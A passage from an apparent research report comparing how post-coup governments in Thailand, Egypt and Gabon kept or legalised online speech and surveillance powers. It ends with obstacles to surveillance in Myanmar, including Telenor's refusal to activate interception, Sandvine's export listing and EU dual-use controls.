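The junta did not always bring charges to win convictions. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights (2021), a group that defends people in political cases, counted 197 people charged under the Computer Crimes Act for political expression during the NCPO's five years. In 42 of the 115 cases, the Act was the only law used. By May 2021 prosecutors had dropped 14 of those 42 cases and courts had dismissed six. Seven had ended in conviction, five of them after guilty pleas, and the other 15 were unresolved or had no reported progress. In a separate protest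 case, the junta's legal representative submitted a document saying that repeated charges were meant to wear protest leaders down, and that jailing them mattered less because it drew criticism from human rights groups. The activist Thanet Anantawong still spent almost three years and ten months in prison over Facebook posts before a court acquitted him.

### The gateway plan and what survived it

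In June 2015 the cabinet ordered a single internet gateway, which would have let officials filter or cut all foreign traffic at one point without asking each provider. The government dropped the plan that autumn after public protest. An official had announced such a gateway within a week of the coup, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2017* (2017). Leaked documents suggested that the military had wanted one since 2006, when a state company lost its monopoly on international connections.

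Parts of the single-gateway plan came back. The 2016 amendments let the ministry run a central blocking system connected to providers' networks, so that officials could block pages without help from company staff. In January 2017 the government approved 5 billion baht for an internet gateway, describing it as a way to make Thailand a digital hub, and that November it set up a state company to run gateways and data centres. The ministry denied that this was the old project, but critics did not believe it. Still, a state gateway that competes with private ones gives officials much less control than a compulsory single one, so the protesters did achieve something lasting.

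### From orders to statutes

Section 279 of the 2017 constitution declares the junta's announcements, orders and acts constitutional and lawful. They remain in force until repealed. Repealing those with the force of law takes an act of parliament, but a prime minister's order or a cabinet resolution is enough for administrative ones. Section 279 therefore put the burden on the junta's opponents, who needed a majority to remove each rule.

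The statutes that the appointed assembly passed while it still sat mattered more for digital rules than section 279 did. The table shows what happened to the main powers.

| Power | How the NCPO first took it | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Making providers block or remove posts | Announcements 12, 17 and 26 of 2014 | Amended Computer Crimes Act and a takedown decree of July 2017 |
| Punishing broadcasters | Announcements 97 and 103 of 2014, order 41 of 2016 | A broadcasting act of 2008 that already allowed it |
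| Controlling the telecom regulator | Section 44 orders | An act of 2017 that put the regulator under a policy commission led by the prime minister |
| Filtering at a single gateway | Cabinet order of 2015 | Dropped, though a state gateway company followed |
| Tying SIM cards to faces or fingerprints | Regulator's rule of 2017 | The same rule |
| Banning gatherings of five or more | Announcement 7 of 2014, order 3 of 2015 | Lifted in December 2018 |
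| Trying civilians in military courts | Announcements 37, 38 and 50 of 2014 | Ended for new offences in September 2016, with pending cases moved to civilian courts in 2019 |

The NCPO gave up the powers that looked most like military rule and kept those that a civilian ministry or regulator could use. In arguing for repeal around the start of 2018, iLaw said that a government wanting to control online content could already do so under the Computer Crimes Act, which had clearer procedures.

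Under the 2017 takedown decree, a company that receives a complaint must remove the content within seven days if it is allegedly false, three days if it is allegedly pornographic, and 24 hours if it allegedly threatens national security. The content's owner can contest the removal only by filing a complaint with the police and then taking it to the company, which decides. Thailand's Supreme Court had earlier accepted 11 days as a reasonable time for removing national-security content, in a case against the director of the news site Prachatai.

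In the weeks before the March 2019 election, the assembly also passed laws on cybersecurity and intelligence. The government had promoted earlier cyber bills in 2015. The Nation's *Calls to hold cyber bills until democracy is restored* reports critics' objection that the bills would let committees read personal data without court orders. An army lieutenant arrived uninvited at the critics' symposium with three soldiers in an armoured Humvee and asked to defend the drafts. The government temporarily withdrew the bills.

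The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 partly met that objection. For a serious threat, officials need a court order to copy data or seize computers, but they can enter premises without one after giving the owner or occupier notice of their grounds. In a "crisis", the highest threat level, they can act at once and inform the court afterwards. A company can appeal only against orders concerning the mildest threats. The National Intelligence Act of the same year has weaker limits. It lets the intelligence agency obtain information by electronic or any other means without a judge's permission, under rules that the prime minister approves.

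Biometric SIM registration did not require a statute. From December 2017, the regulator required a fingerprint or face scan from anyone buying a SIM card. The elected government that took office in July 2019 kept the rule and applied it most strictly in the southern border provinces, where the state is fighting a separatist insurgency. Existing customers there, unlike those in Bangkok, had to register their faces, and in 2020 operators cut off many who had not. The security case was that insurgents had set off bombs with mobile phones.

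### Pegasus under an elected government

The clearest evidence of surveillance in practice dates from after the junta. In July 2022 Citizen Lab, a spyware research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had infected the phones of at least 30 Thai activists, academics, lawyers and campaigners with Pegasus. The Israeli company NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells the program only to governments. Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then read its messages and switch on its microphone. Citizen Lab examined the phones with iLaw and the regional rights group DigitalReach after Apple had warned some of the owners. It dated the infections to between October 2020 and November 2021, during large protests for Prayuth's resignation and reform of the monarchy. The targets included some of iLaw's staff.

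Citizen Lab did not identify the agency responsible. The digital minister, Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn, told parliament that Thai authorities used such software in security and drug cases, but denied that his ministry did. In November 2024 a Bangkok court dismissed an activist's lawsuit against NSO because he had not proved that Pegasus had infected his phone. The timing, the choice of targets and NSO's sales policy point to a Thai state body, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had a warrant, relied on the intelligence act or ignored the law.

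The Pegasus case is limited evidence about whether the junta's rules outlast the people who made them, because those people were still in office. Prayuth had led the coup, and in 2019 the 250 senators whom the NCPO had chosen voted with the elected house to keep him as prime minister. The period after the 2023 election is a better test, because Pheu Thai, the party the 2014 coup had removed from power, then led a coalition government with parties close to the army. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Thailand 2025* reports that documents leaked in 2025, under that coalition, revealed coordinated cyber operations against civil society and opposition groups. An opposition member of parliament had produced documents attributing such work to a joint army and police team. Changing the governing party did not stop units that were already doing this work.

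### Who repealed what

Prayuth made the largest single repeal of junta orders in July 2019, days before the NCPO dissolved. His last section 44 order revoked about 100 earlier orders, including some on the media and military courts, Thai PBS World reported. His deputy prime minister said the government was keeping the orders that were still necessary until new laws could replace them. The July order let soldiers keep their power under order 3 of 2015 to hold people for up to seven days.

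In December 2020 the Constitutional Court went further than section 279 seemed to allow and struck down the criminal penalties in Announcements 29 and 41 for failing to report, as disproportionate. The case concerned Worachet Pakeerut, a law professor who was abroad when the NCPO summoned him in 2014 and did not return in time. A Thai court that had accepted the coup could therefore still review its leaders' orders, although it did so six years later, after they had stopped issuing summonses.

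The same court has also hindered efforts to change other speech law. In January 2024 it ruled that the Move Forward party's campaign to amend the royal defamation offence amounted to an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and in August it dissolved the party, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election. No junta wrote that offence, section 112 of the criminal code, but prosecutors have often combined it with charges under the Computer Crimes Act.

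Bills to repeal the junta's orders made slow progress. In December 2021 the House of Representatives debated iLaw's bill to cancel some of the junta's 556 announcements and orders, which more than 13,000 voters had signed, according to Thai PBS World's *Battle to cancel ‘anti-democratic’ orders of Thai junta enters Parliament*. The House voted it down. The appointed senators could only have delayed the bill, because the House can overrule them on ordinary legislation after 180 days. The obstacle was therefore the elected majority that supported Prayuth as prime minister.

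After the 2023 election almost every party supported repeal in principle. The conservative Bhumjaithai party filed a bill in January 2024, and Move Forward, then the main opposition, backed it. A Bhumjaithai member said his group had studied 240 orders and found that 71 had already become law, according to The Nation's *Opposition leader Move Forward backs Bhumjaithai’s plan to annul NCPO orders*. His total of 240 is far below 556, probably because he left out many orders about particular people or appointments. That February, the Thai Parliament (2024) published a consultation paper that listed assembly, press freedom and personal liberty among the rights the orders had restricted.

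The House gave the work to a committee under Chaturon Chaisang, a Pheu Thai politician whom the NCPO had prosecuted for refusing its summons and for criticising the coup at a press conference. After seven months the committee had agreed to repeal 23 orders, in line with the cabinet's recommendations, and hoped to add others, according to Bangkok Post's *Bill eyes National Council for Peace and Order order repeals*. On 30 July 2025 the House voted 402 to 0 to repeal 55 orders. It left 22 others in place because other laws had to change first or the agencies concerned wanted to keep them for now, VietnamPlus' *Thai lower house approves repeal of military junta's key orders* reports. The House also voted 406 to 0 to undo an order that had reshaped the administration of the southern provinces.

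The bill on the 55 orders still needed Senate approval. In December 2025 Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul dissolved parliament, and under section 147 of the constitution unfinished bills lapse unless a new cabinet asks parliament to resume them. Thairath's *Cabinet Accelerates 24 Pending Bills* (2026) lists the unfinished government bills that the new cabinet was reviewing in April 2026, and none of them repeals NCPO orders. This could mean either that the Senate approved the repeal before the dissolution or that the government let it drop. In May 2026 a bill to repeal the junta's education orders was among the opposition bills still awaiting a cabinet decision, according to Thairath's *“Parit” Urges Attention to Tomorrow’s Cabinet Meeting* (2026).

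### How many speech orders remain

iLaw's guide names 16 orders that restricted gatherings, political parties, people under summons or the media. At least four have lost their effect: the original ban on gatherings of five, the ban on party activity, and the two announcements whose penalties the Constitutional Court struck down. No more than 12 can still matter, and the real number is probably well below that, because Prayuth's order of 2019 covered media restrictions and the House chose 55 more orders to repeal in 2025.

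A low count is a poor measure of how freely Thais can speak, because the powers to block pages, remove posts and collect traffic data now rest on ordinary acts that the repeal bills did not cover. The votes therefore fit the view that governments of all kinds find such rules useful. Thailand is an imperfect test of that view, though, because voters do not elect the Senate that replaced the junta-appointed one in 2024, and the Constitutional Court has shown that it will punish a party for trying to change speech law on the monarchy.

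A new constitution could drop section 279. In May 2026 the People's Party, Move Forward's successor, was preparing an amendment to start drafting one. Bhumjaithai's rival plan would require at least 50 of the 200 senators to support the finished text, according to Thairath's *Peoples Party Resubmits Six Bills Rejected by Cabinet to Parliament* (2026). The People's Party objected that any group controlling more than 150 senators could then dictate what the constitution says. The party also refiled a bill to move military misconduct cases out of military courts, after the cabinet had declined to revive it.

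Parliament has done more to help people charged under these laws than to change the laws. EU SEE's *Parliament dissolution leads to lapse of Amnesty Bill* records that an amnesty bill lapsed in the Senate when parliament was dissolved, but the new House passed it on 8 July 2026 by 306 votes to 141. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights (2026) report that the act, published on 23 August, covers political assembly and expression between January 2005 and July 2025, though it does not apply automatically. Prachatai notes that it excludes royal defamation, even in cases against minors. Ordinary defamation also remains a crime, and FIDH (2026), an international federation of human rights groups, found that people still faced criminal defamation cases over speech on matters of public interest.

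## Egypt and Gabon: decrees put before a later parliament

Thailand's section 279 kept the junta's orders in force until opponents found a majority to repeal them. Egypt's constitution of January 2014 instead required a decree's supporters to find a majority to keep it. Under article 156, the president may issue decree-laws while there is no House of Representatives, but a new House must debate and approve them within fifteen days of its first sitting. Any decree-law it does not approve loses its force retroactively, unless the House lets the past effects stand. Similarly, an Italian government decree lapses after 60 days unless parliament turns it into a statute.

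Gabon's constitution also requires parliament to vote on ordinances. The leader of the 2023 coup issued an ordinance about social media in February 2026, after he had won an election and shortly before an elected National Assembly was due to meet. Egypt's parliament, by contrast, dealt with decrees issued by a coup government.

### Fifteen days for about 340 laws

Egypt's presidents made laws by decree, without a parliament, between July 2013 and January 2016. Adly Mansour was interim president until June 2014, when Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the army chief who had led the coup, succeeded him after winning an election. Many of their decree-laws dealt with budgets, taxes and salaries, but two had a large effect on dissent.

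Mansour's protest law of November 2013 required organisers of any public gathering of more than ten people to notify the police at least three working days ahead, and let the interior ministry ban the gathering. Alaa Abd El Fattah, a blogger and software developer, received a five-year sentence over a small protest held two days after Mansour signed the law.

Sisi's counter-terrorism law of August 2015 applied more directly to online speech. Setting up a website to promote ideas that call for terrorist acts carries at least five years in prison. Publishing false news about attacks or military operations that contradicts the defence ministry's statements carries a fine of 200,000 to 500,000 pounds, then about 25,000 to 64,000 dollars. The draft had set at least two years in prison for this offence, but the cabinet dropped the prison term after the journalists' union objected. The law also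 lets prosecutors order the recording of conversations and messages for 30 days and renew the order as often as they like, according to *The Internet and the Law in Egypt Series* (2021) by the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), an Egyptian rights group.

The new House met on 10 January 2016. Most counts put the number of decree-laws awaiting it at 341 or 342, or about 23 for each of the fifteen days it had to review them. The deputies approved all but one. They voted 332 to 150 to reject a civil service law that changed pay and promotion for more than six million state employees. Sisi publicly criticised the rejection, and the House passed a revised version later that year.

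The deputies evidently had some power, because they rejected the civil service law, a decree that had angered millions of voters, in the same fortnight that they approved the counter-terrorism law. But nobody could have examined 340 laws properly in that time, and rejecting many of them would have thrown contracts, taxes and court judgments into doubt. A cautious House might reasonably have approved nearly everything and amended the worst texts later.

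Egypt's parliament amended the counter-terrorism law to make it stricter. The most important changes came in late 2021, days after Sisi ended a nationwide state of emergency that had lasted more than four years. They gave the president standing powers to impose measures such as curfews and evacuations, and set fines for recording a terrorism trial without permission. If the war against jihadists in Sinai had been the main reason for the law, the end of the emergency would have been a natural time to relax it.

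Mansour issued the protest law two months before Article 156 took effect, so it is doubtful whether the House had to review it at all. In December 2016 the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the interior ministry's power to ban protests, and in 2017 the House amended the law so that the ministry has to ask a judge for a ban. The ruling led to the clearest loosening of either law, though it left the notice rule and the prison terms in place.

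### From decree-laws to ordinary statutes

After January 2016 Sisi needed the House to pass new laws, and it readily did. In 2015, when he could still issue laws by decree, his cabinet had approved a draft cybercrime law, but he did not issue it. A later draft went to the House in February 2018. Its communications committee debated the text for over a month, the House passed it in June, and Sisi signed it in August, according to the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy (TIMEP). By then the authorities had blocked more than 500 websites without a clear legal procedure. The law created a procedure that included court approval and appeals, which officials had emphasised, but it did not unblock the sites.

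Providers must keep records for 180 days of users' identities, traffic and devices, and of the content of communications where the provider controls it. The telecom regulator can add other data. Egypt had about 62 million internet users in 2020, so the rule covers tens of millions of people. A company that fails to store the data faces a fine of 5 to 10 million Egyptian pounds, about 280,000 to 560,000 dollars when the law passed. Refusing to block a site can bring a year in prison, and a fine of up to 20 million pounds if the refusal harms national security.

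An investigator who wants these records needs a reasoned order from the prosecution or another investigating authority, which lasts 30 days and can be renewed once. The security agencies can rely on an older law, the telecom law of 2003, which a parliament passed under President Hosni Mubarak. Article 64 requires operators to install, at their own expense, whatever the army and the security agencies need to do their work. AFTE reads this as permission to monitor users without a judge's approval. The same article forbids encryption equipment without the consent of the regulator, the army and the security agencies, which could criminalize almost anyone with a messaging app.

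Inherited law therefore explains more about access to data than the coup does, but the speech offences are newer. The 2018 law punishes attacks on "family values", and in July 2020 a Cairo court used that clause to sentence two young women, Haneen Hossam and Mawada al-Adham, to two years each over their TikTok videos. An appeal court overturned the prison terms, but prosecutors then charged both women with human trafficking and won convictions.

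A media law that Egypt's House of Representatives passed in July 2018 treats any personal website, blog or social media account with at least 5,000 followers as a media outlet. Owners must not publish false news or incite people to break the law, and the Supreme Council for Media Regulation, whose head the president appoints, can suspend or block their accounts. The threshold is low, since a football blogger or a village pharmacist can reach it without employing anyone to check facts, though there is a case for holding people with large audiences to higher standards.

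In 2020 the House also passed a data protection law that should have limited surveillance. It gave Egyptians rights over their personal data for the first time, partly because the government wanted foreign investment. But the law exempts the national security agencies and the central bank. The interior ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service each have a seat on the board of the centre that enforces the law, alongside other officials and three experts. The government took until November 2025 to issue the detailed regulations, and then gave companies a year to comply.

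The House approved the most recent law, a code of criminal procedure, in April 2025. It lets investigating judges, and in some kinds of case prosecutors, order the interception of calls, messages and social media accounts for renewable periods of 30 days. Lawyers, journalists and UN experts criticised the bill. In September Sisi sent it back, asking for clearer limits on police entry into homes and more alternatives to pretrial detention. The House made the changes within weeks, and he signed the code in November, to take effect in October 2026. Sisi could have had political reasons for appearing more careful than parliament, but the House changed the bill only when he asked, and prosecutors kept their interception powers.

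### Equipment that no parliament voted on

Egypt is known to have acquired surveillance equipment both before and after the House returned. In March 2014, while Mansour was still issuing decree-laws, the French company Nexa Technologies sold Egypt an interception system called Cerebro, which can follow a person's communications from a phone number or email address. The French magazine *Télérama* reported that the United Arab Emirates had paid for it. French judges later investigated the company over the sale.

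In March 2018, Citizen Lab, the spyware research group that examined the Thai phones, reported that traffic inspection devices on Telecom Egypt's network were intercepting visits to unencrypted websites and redirecting people to advertisements and pages that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. The group bought a second-hand device made by Sandvine, a Canadian-American company, and found that its forged replies matched those in Egypt. It also linked the equipment to the blocking of news and human rights sites. Sandvine disputed the findings.

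The same technique can deliver spyware. When a phone requests an unencrypted page, a device on the network can reply before the real site does and redirect the phone to a server that infects it. Citizen Lab found in 2023 that someone had tried this on Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who had announced he would run against Sisi. Whenever he opened certain unencrypted sites over his Vodafone Egypt connection, the network redirected his phone to a server meant to infect it with Predator, spyware sold to governments. Citizen Lab traced the redirection to a Sandvine device inside Egypt and concluded with high confidence that the Egyptian government was responsible. The United States restricted exports to Sandvine the following year.

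Researchers could examine the phones that received the company's forged replies, but cameras are harder to study from outside. In 2019 the American company Honeywell announced a security system for the new administrative capital east of Cairo, with more than 6,000 cameras and software to monitor crowds and flag suspicious behaviour. The district had few residents when the project began, so the cameras may have mostly covered ministries. The data protection law does not cover footage held by the security agencies.

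These dates do not suggest that having no parliament mattered much to purchasing. Egypt bought equipment when an interim president could make any law he wanted, and kept buying or using it under Sisi while the House was sitting. The House could have asked about the contracts in budget debates, but security spending is largely secret.

### Gabon's ordinance and the social media ban

President Ali Bongo's government cut Gabon's internet on election day in August 2023. Officers overthrew him on 30 August, just after the electoral authority declared him the winner, and, unusually for a coup, service returned the same day. Their leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, put a new constitution to a referendum in November 2024 and won the presidential election of April 2025 with about 95% of the vote. His party then won most seats in the National Assembly.

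Teachers and other public employees began protesting over pay and working conditions in December 2025. On 17 February 2026 the media regulator, the High Authority for Communication (HAC), suspended social media "until further notice" without involving a court. According to EU SEE, the HAC blamed defamatory and hateful posts and based its decision on a 2016 communication law from Bongo's presidency.

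*Gabon blocked social media* (Xynou, 2026) used OONI's network tests and found signs that WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube were blocked from the next day. The Internet Society (2026) adds Telegram but notes that X still worked. Some tests of the blocked services succeeded, which suggests that not every network blocked all of them, though there were too few tests to be sure.

On 26 February, nine days after the suspension, the government issued Ordinance 0011/PR/2026 on social media. The Assembly's session opened the following week, on 2 March, and the government could have sent the deputies a bill then. It did not publish the text until 8 April, so urgency hardly explains the choice of an ordinance. Miranda Law Firm (2026) lists ordinances of the same date on land ownership and trade unions, which suggests that the government was using the last days of the recess to issue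 several ordinances together.

The ordinance has 55 articles. Users must give their name, address and personal identification number, and platforms must verify the identity of users living in Gabon, according to Quenum (2026), in *Gabon Ends Social Media Anonymity With Sweeping Digital Law*. People who help spread illegal content share liability for it, and administrators of online groups must moderate them. Children under 16 need a parent's permission. Platforms must label AI-generated content, and the ordinance bans deepfakes that attack a person's dignity or are used to manipulate.

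Under the ordinance, a court can order the removal of content or the suspension of an account within 24 hours, which is closer to the French model than anything in Niger's decrees. Penalties reach five years in prison and fines of 50 million CFA francs (about $89,000). The rules cover any platform accessible from Gabon, including foreign ones.

### A vote while the platforms were blocked

The deputies considered this text while the ban was still in force. On 11 May Geoffroy Foumboula Libeka, a civil society activist who had at first supported the suspension, asked the HAC to lift it, pointing out that state institutions other than the presidency were ignoring it. EU SEE's *Social media ban in Gabon remains in place* (2026) reports that on 28 May the HAC's president, Germain Ngoyo Moussavou, said lifting the ban depended on parliament adopting the new legal framework. Deputies who disliked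 the ordinance therefore had reason to think that voting against it would prolong the ban.

Nine deputies still declined to support it, with seven abstaining and two voting against, according to Gabonews' *Réseaux sociaux au Gabon*, a commentary of 20 June. The government daily L'Union reported that the Assembly adopted eighteen texts that same day, and described the sitting as unanimous (*Assemblée nationale : dix-huit textes adoptés en plénière !*). Jean Gaspard Ntoutoume Ayi, a deputy for Akanda, said he had refused to vote for four texts during the session, including a new communication code. He argued that offences on social media should go before a criminal judge, and that the HAC "is not the morality police".

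According to allAfrica's *Gabon* (2026), the Assembly added safeguards against fraud to the land ordinance issued on the same day, and the deputies passed the text over some colleagues' objections after the Senate had revised it. It is unclear whether the deputies changed anything in the social media ordinance.

Ntoutoume Ayi also said that, of the session's 34 texts, the Assembly adopted 22 and rejected one, six ordinances lapsed because time ran out, and five were still pending, according to Gabon Actu's *Session parlementaire : Ntoutoume Ayi défend ses choix* (2026). The official record shows 23 of 33 texts adopted. The Senate passed 16 ordinances, according to Gabon Actu's *Senat* (2026), so if the Senate and Assembly lists cover the same batch, more than a quarter of the ordinances failed.

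That would be a far higher failure rate than Egypt's, but opposition may have had little to do with it. The Assembly's speaker, Michel Régis Onanga Ndiaye, complained that bills had arrived with documents missing and said he would refuse such files in future. In a speech reported in L'Union's *Assemblée nationale : refus de toute forme de complaisance*, he also insisted that the Assembly was no rubber stamp and warned that the people would hold deputies responsible if they betrayed the spirit of the coup.

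Parliament had adopted the social media rules by the time its session closed on 30 June, but the ban continued for almost four more months. The HAC lifted it on 24 October, citing the new laws and working arrangements with TikTok, Meta and YouTube (L'Union's *Gabon : la HAC lève la mesure de suspension des réseaux sociaux*). Two days later, the HAC's president said in an interview that the suspension had been meant to give the government time to write the missing laws (L'Union's *Ngoyo Moussavou : "Il n'était pas question que les réseaux sociaux deviennent*). He said TikTok had trained his staff to use a tool for priority reports of harmful content, but with Meta there were so far only proposals on protecting children and an offer of training. That is less than the HAC's communiqué had implied, and much less than checking every Gabonese user's identity.

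The HAC used the ordinance without waiting for the platforms. On 10 August it suspended the news site Info241, which had reported on a YouTube video that accused the president of misusing public funds and made claims about his sexuality. The HAC cited the rule on shared liability for illegal content, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Gabon's online news outlet Info241 suspended for publishing allegations about president* (2026). The communication code limits suspensions for a first offence to 30 days, but this one had no end date. Ngoyo Moussavou replied that Info241 had never met the legal requirements for an online outlet. That could justify some sanction, but it doesn't explain why the regulator also needed a rule about sharing.

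### What the two parliaments changed

Neither parliament removed a major restriction on online speech from the decrees it reviewed. This is because most deputies in Cairo and Libreville supported the president who had issued the decrees, and under the veto-player model such a majority accepts nearly anything he wants. Neither country has a rule that protects old decrees, as Thailand does, and a decree lapses if parliament does not approve it. Egypt's deputies did reject a decree on public sector pay, and Gabon's amended one on land, but both subjects affect the income or property of people whose support deputies need.

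Gabon's parliament did produce a public record that a cabinet would not have. Newspapers could report who objected to the communication code and why, and deputies had to explain the social media rules to their constituents. According to L'Union's *Okondja : quatre lois expliquées aux chefs des quartiers* (2026), one deputy told neighbourhood chiefs in Okondja, in the south-east, in August that audio messages could now serve as evidence, so voters there at least knew which deputy to hold responsible.

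Parliamentary approval can also make a rule harder to remove. Gabon's ordinance could have lapsed without a vote, but once ratified it can be repealed only by a new statute, as has been true of Egypt's counter-terrorism law since January 2016. Gabon's government gave digital companies twelve months to comply, so the identity checks should become enforceable in the first half of 2027. The HAC has already shown that it is willing to block platforms for eight months, so it might block those that refuse to carry out the checks.

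## What has limited surveillance under these governments

Elected deputies in Cairo and Libreville did little to restrain their presidents, and most juntas rule without elected deputies. These governments still face obstacles, such as rebels who hold territory, phone companies that refuse to cooperate and equipment that does not work. An obstacle can stop surveillance, delay it, or push officials to get the same information another way. The last outcome is easy to miss because a government that loses a wiretapping system seems less able to monitor people, even if its police respond by searching more phones.

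By this measure, loss of territory has had the clearest effect. A supplier's refusal, backed by sanctions, caused one well-documented delay in Myanmar, and a lack of skills has probably caused others. Users' precautions reduce what officials see. Regional courts rank last because none of their rulings is known to have stopped a coup government from watching people or cutting their connections.

### Territory and shutdowns

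Myanmar's army often cuts the networks in places where it is fighting. In February 2026 it cut phone lines during an operation near Wetlet, in Sagaing Region, that displaced nearly 10,000 villagers, according to the Myanmar Internet Project. Near Ywangan, in Shan State, it imposed a nightly "digital curfew" from 8 pm. In Katha the following month, only MEC, an army-owned company, still provided service. During that blackout a bomb hit a monastery sheltering displaced people and killed more than 60 civilians.

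A shutdown is a poor substitute for surveillance because, although it stops people from reporting where soldiers are, it also prevents Myanmar's army from collecting call records and phone locations. Officers would have less reason to cut service if they could read the messages and arrest the senders. In towns it controls, the army uses identity checks to make arrests. It reported 746 arrests over two months, about 12 a day, at checkpoints and during overnight checks of guest lists, according to Burma News International. Not every outage is evidence of a shutdown order, since some of those listed by the Myanmar Internet Project, which opposes the junta, came from power failures or damaged batteries. But even an outage nobody ordered prevents the army from monitoring phones that have lost their signal.

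Armed groups and resistance bodies also restrict communication in areas outside the army's control. The Arakan Army, which holds most of Rakhine State, confiscated privately owned Starlink terminals, then said it would return them and accept applications to lease others. Access there cost about 10,000 kyat (2.35 dollars) an hour. The Arakan Army also limited each village in Rathedaung Township to one phone. The Karen National Union, an ethnic armed organisation in the south-east, banned locals in one township from using phones, citing security. Resistance bodies in several townships of Sagaing suspended or restricted Starlink because they feared air raids.

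People reasonably fear that a post or a call can help a pilot find a target, but a woman in Sagaing told the project that residents also need the internet to receive air raid alerts. The reports describe rationing, taxes and bans, but not armed groups reading people's messages. However, whoever holds a village's only terminal decides who connects and can easily notice who does. The army's loss of territory has stopped much of its surveillance in these places, and local commanders have replaced it with simpler controls.

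### Telenor's refusal and sale

Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army took power. It refused to switch on live interception and then left the country. The fullest account is the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025). These contact points, which governments set up to hear complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, issue non-binding findings.

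After the coup in Myanmar, Telenor refused the junta's demands to activate its interception equipment, citing sanctions and its own values. Telenor had bought the equipment from the German company Utimaco in November 2017, in a deal that Huawei facilitated, and received it in February 2018, according to Justice For Myanmar (2025). The European Union restricted the supply of such equipment to Myanmar two months later, and Norway did the same in July, but Telenor still installed and tested the system and made it "ready for use".

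The contact point found that the interception software needed updates before it could work, and the sanctions barred anyone from supplying them. Burma News International's *Telenor Group violating sanctions by installing telecoms spy system* reports that Utimaco denies having given any support after 27 April 2018. Together, the refusal and the missing updates kept live interception off Telenor's network for almost 14 months, from the coup until the sale closed on 25 March 2022. This applies only to Telenor, which said that all operators had to activate their equipment.

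The sale then removed the company that had caused the delay. Telenor sold the business for 105 million dollars to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The authorities approved the sale only if a local partner held the majority, and that partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, had close ties to the junta. Telenor's chief executive confirmed that the interception system would stay in place, according to Justice For Myanmar's *Telenor is aiding and abetting further sanctions violations* (2022). It is not publicly known whether the new owner switched it on. Campaigners also accuse the network, now called ATOM, of hosting the Geedge gateway, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

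Telenor's refusal did not extend to stored records. Phone companies routinely keep call logs, so Telenor could hand them over without new equipment and without breaching an equipment ban. Myanmar's authorities made 70 requests for customers' past data in 2019, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021, and each request could cover several people. Telenor met 86%, 94% and 96% of them. It met every request from the junta, so the few refusals in 2021 presumably date from January, before the coup. The junta could not hear the calls, but the location in a call record may be more useful than a recording for finding someone in hiding.

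Telenor argues that it had no choice because refusal could have led to "imprisonment, torture or the death penalty" for its local staff (Hallam, 2026, *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*). That danger was real. The contact point accepted that Telenor faced severe dilemmas but found that it should not have systematically put its employees' safety ahead of its customers'. It also thought customer data had probably been "part of a puzzle" that helped the authorities identify people, though it could not trace the effect in individual cases. Telenor (2025) disputes several of these conclusions.

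The strongest criticism of Telenor is that it did not prepare before the coup. Its risk assessments had not considered full military rule, although the army had ruled Myanmar for decades, and it had no exit plan. In 2020 or earlier, before soldiers were threatening its staff, it could have decided how little data to keep, how to warn customers, and what to delete in an emergency. By 2021 those choices were dangerous. Telenor refused when an activist, Ko Ye, asked it to delete his records, according to SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*.

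In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of customers whose data the junta received. It claims 9,000 euros for each customer and says Telenor shared data linked to at least 1,253 phone numbers. If every number belonged to a different person, the claim would come to about 11.3 million euros, or roughly an eighth of the sale price. Aung Thu, an activist whom a court later convicted under terrorism laws, and the widow of the executed politician Phyo Zeyar Thaw also seek compensation for financial losses.

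On 17 September a district court allowed the case to proceed as an opt-out class action, which covers all affected customers without requiring them to join. People in Myanmar can therefore be covered without the danger of putting their names to the lawsuit. Telenor appealed on 16 October and the plaintiffs replied on 2 November, according to *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that supports the plaintiffs. Justice For Myanmar and the Norwegian branch of the International Commission of Jurists have also asked Norway's police to investigate whether installing and transferring the interception system broke sanctions.

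A judgment against Telenor would make other operators think about customer data before they enter a country where the army might seize power. It could also persuade cautious companies to stay out of such countries, leaving the market to operators whose home courts would never hear a case like this.

### Sandvine's listing and withdrawal

In February 2024 the US Commerce Department added Sandvine, a supplier of filtering equipment, to its Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence to obtain American technology, and officials often refuse one. Citizen Lab had found Sandvine's devices on Egyptian networks. The department said the company's technology had enabled mass web monitoring and censorship in Egypt and the targeting of political figures and activists, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US blacklists Sandvine for censorship, web monitoring in Egypt*.

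Within eight months of being placed on the US Entity List, Sandvine replaced its leadership and announced that it would sell mainly to democracies. By 21 October 2024 it had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, and the Commerce Department took it off the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). Officials presented the case as proof that the list can improve corporate behaviour. The company has since renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

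The effect on Egyptians is much less clear. The announcement does not name the countries Sandvine left or mention what Egypt uses now. Devices already installed there could have kept working for a while after Sandvine left. Egypt could also find another supplier, as Pakistan did. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan's national filtering system had used Sandvine's technology until the company withdrew in 2023, and that Geedge then supplied the next version. Pakistan's elected government made the change within a few years, and Egypt has more money to spend.

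### Export controls and sanctions

The EU's main control on surveillance exports is its 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Companies need a licence to export listed interception equipment. For unlisted cyber-surveillance items, a company needs a licence if its government warns that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company's own checks point to such a use, it must inform the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

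This test depends heavily on what exporters look for and report. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecom systems. A phone interception system fits that definition well, but a visible street camera and the servers that store its footage fit it poorly, even if software behind the camera recognises faces. A buyer can assemble a city surveillance system largely from parts that need no licence.

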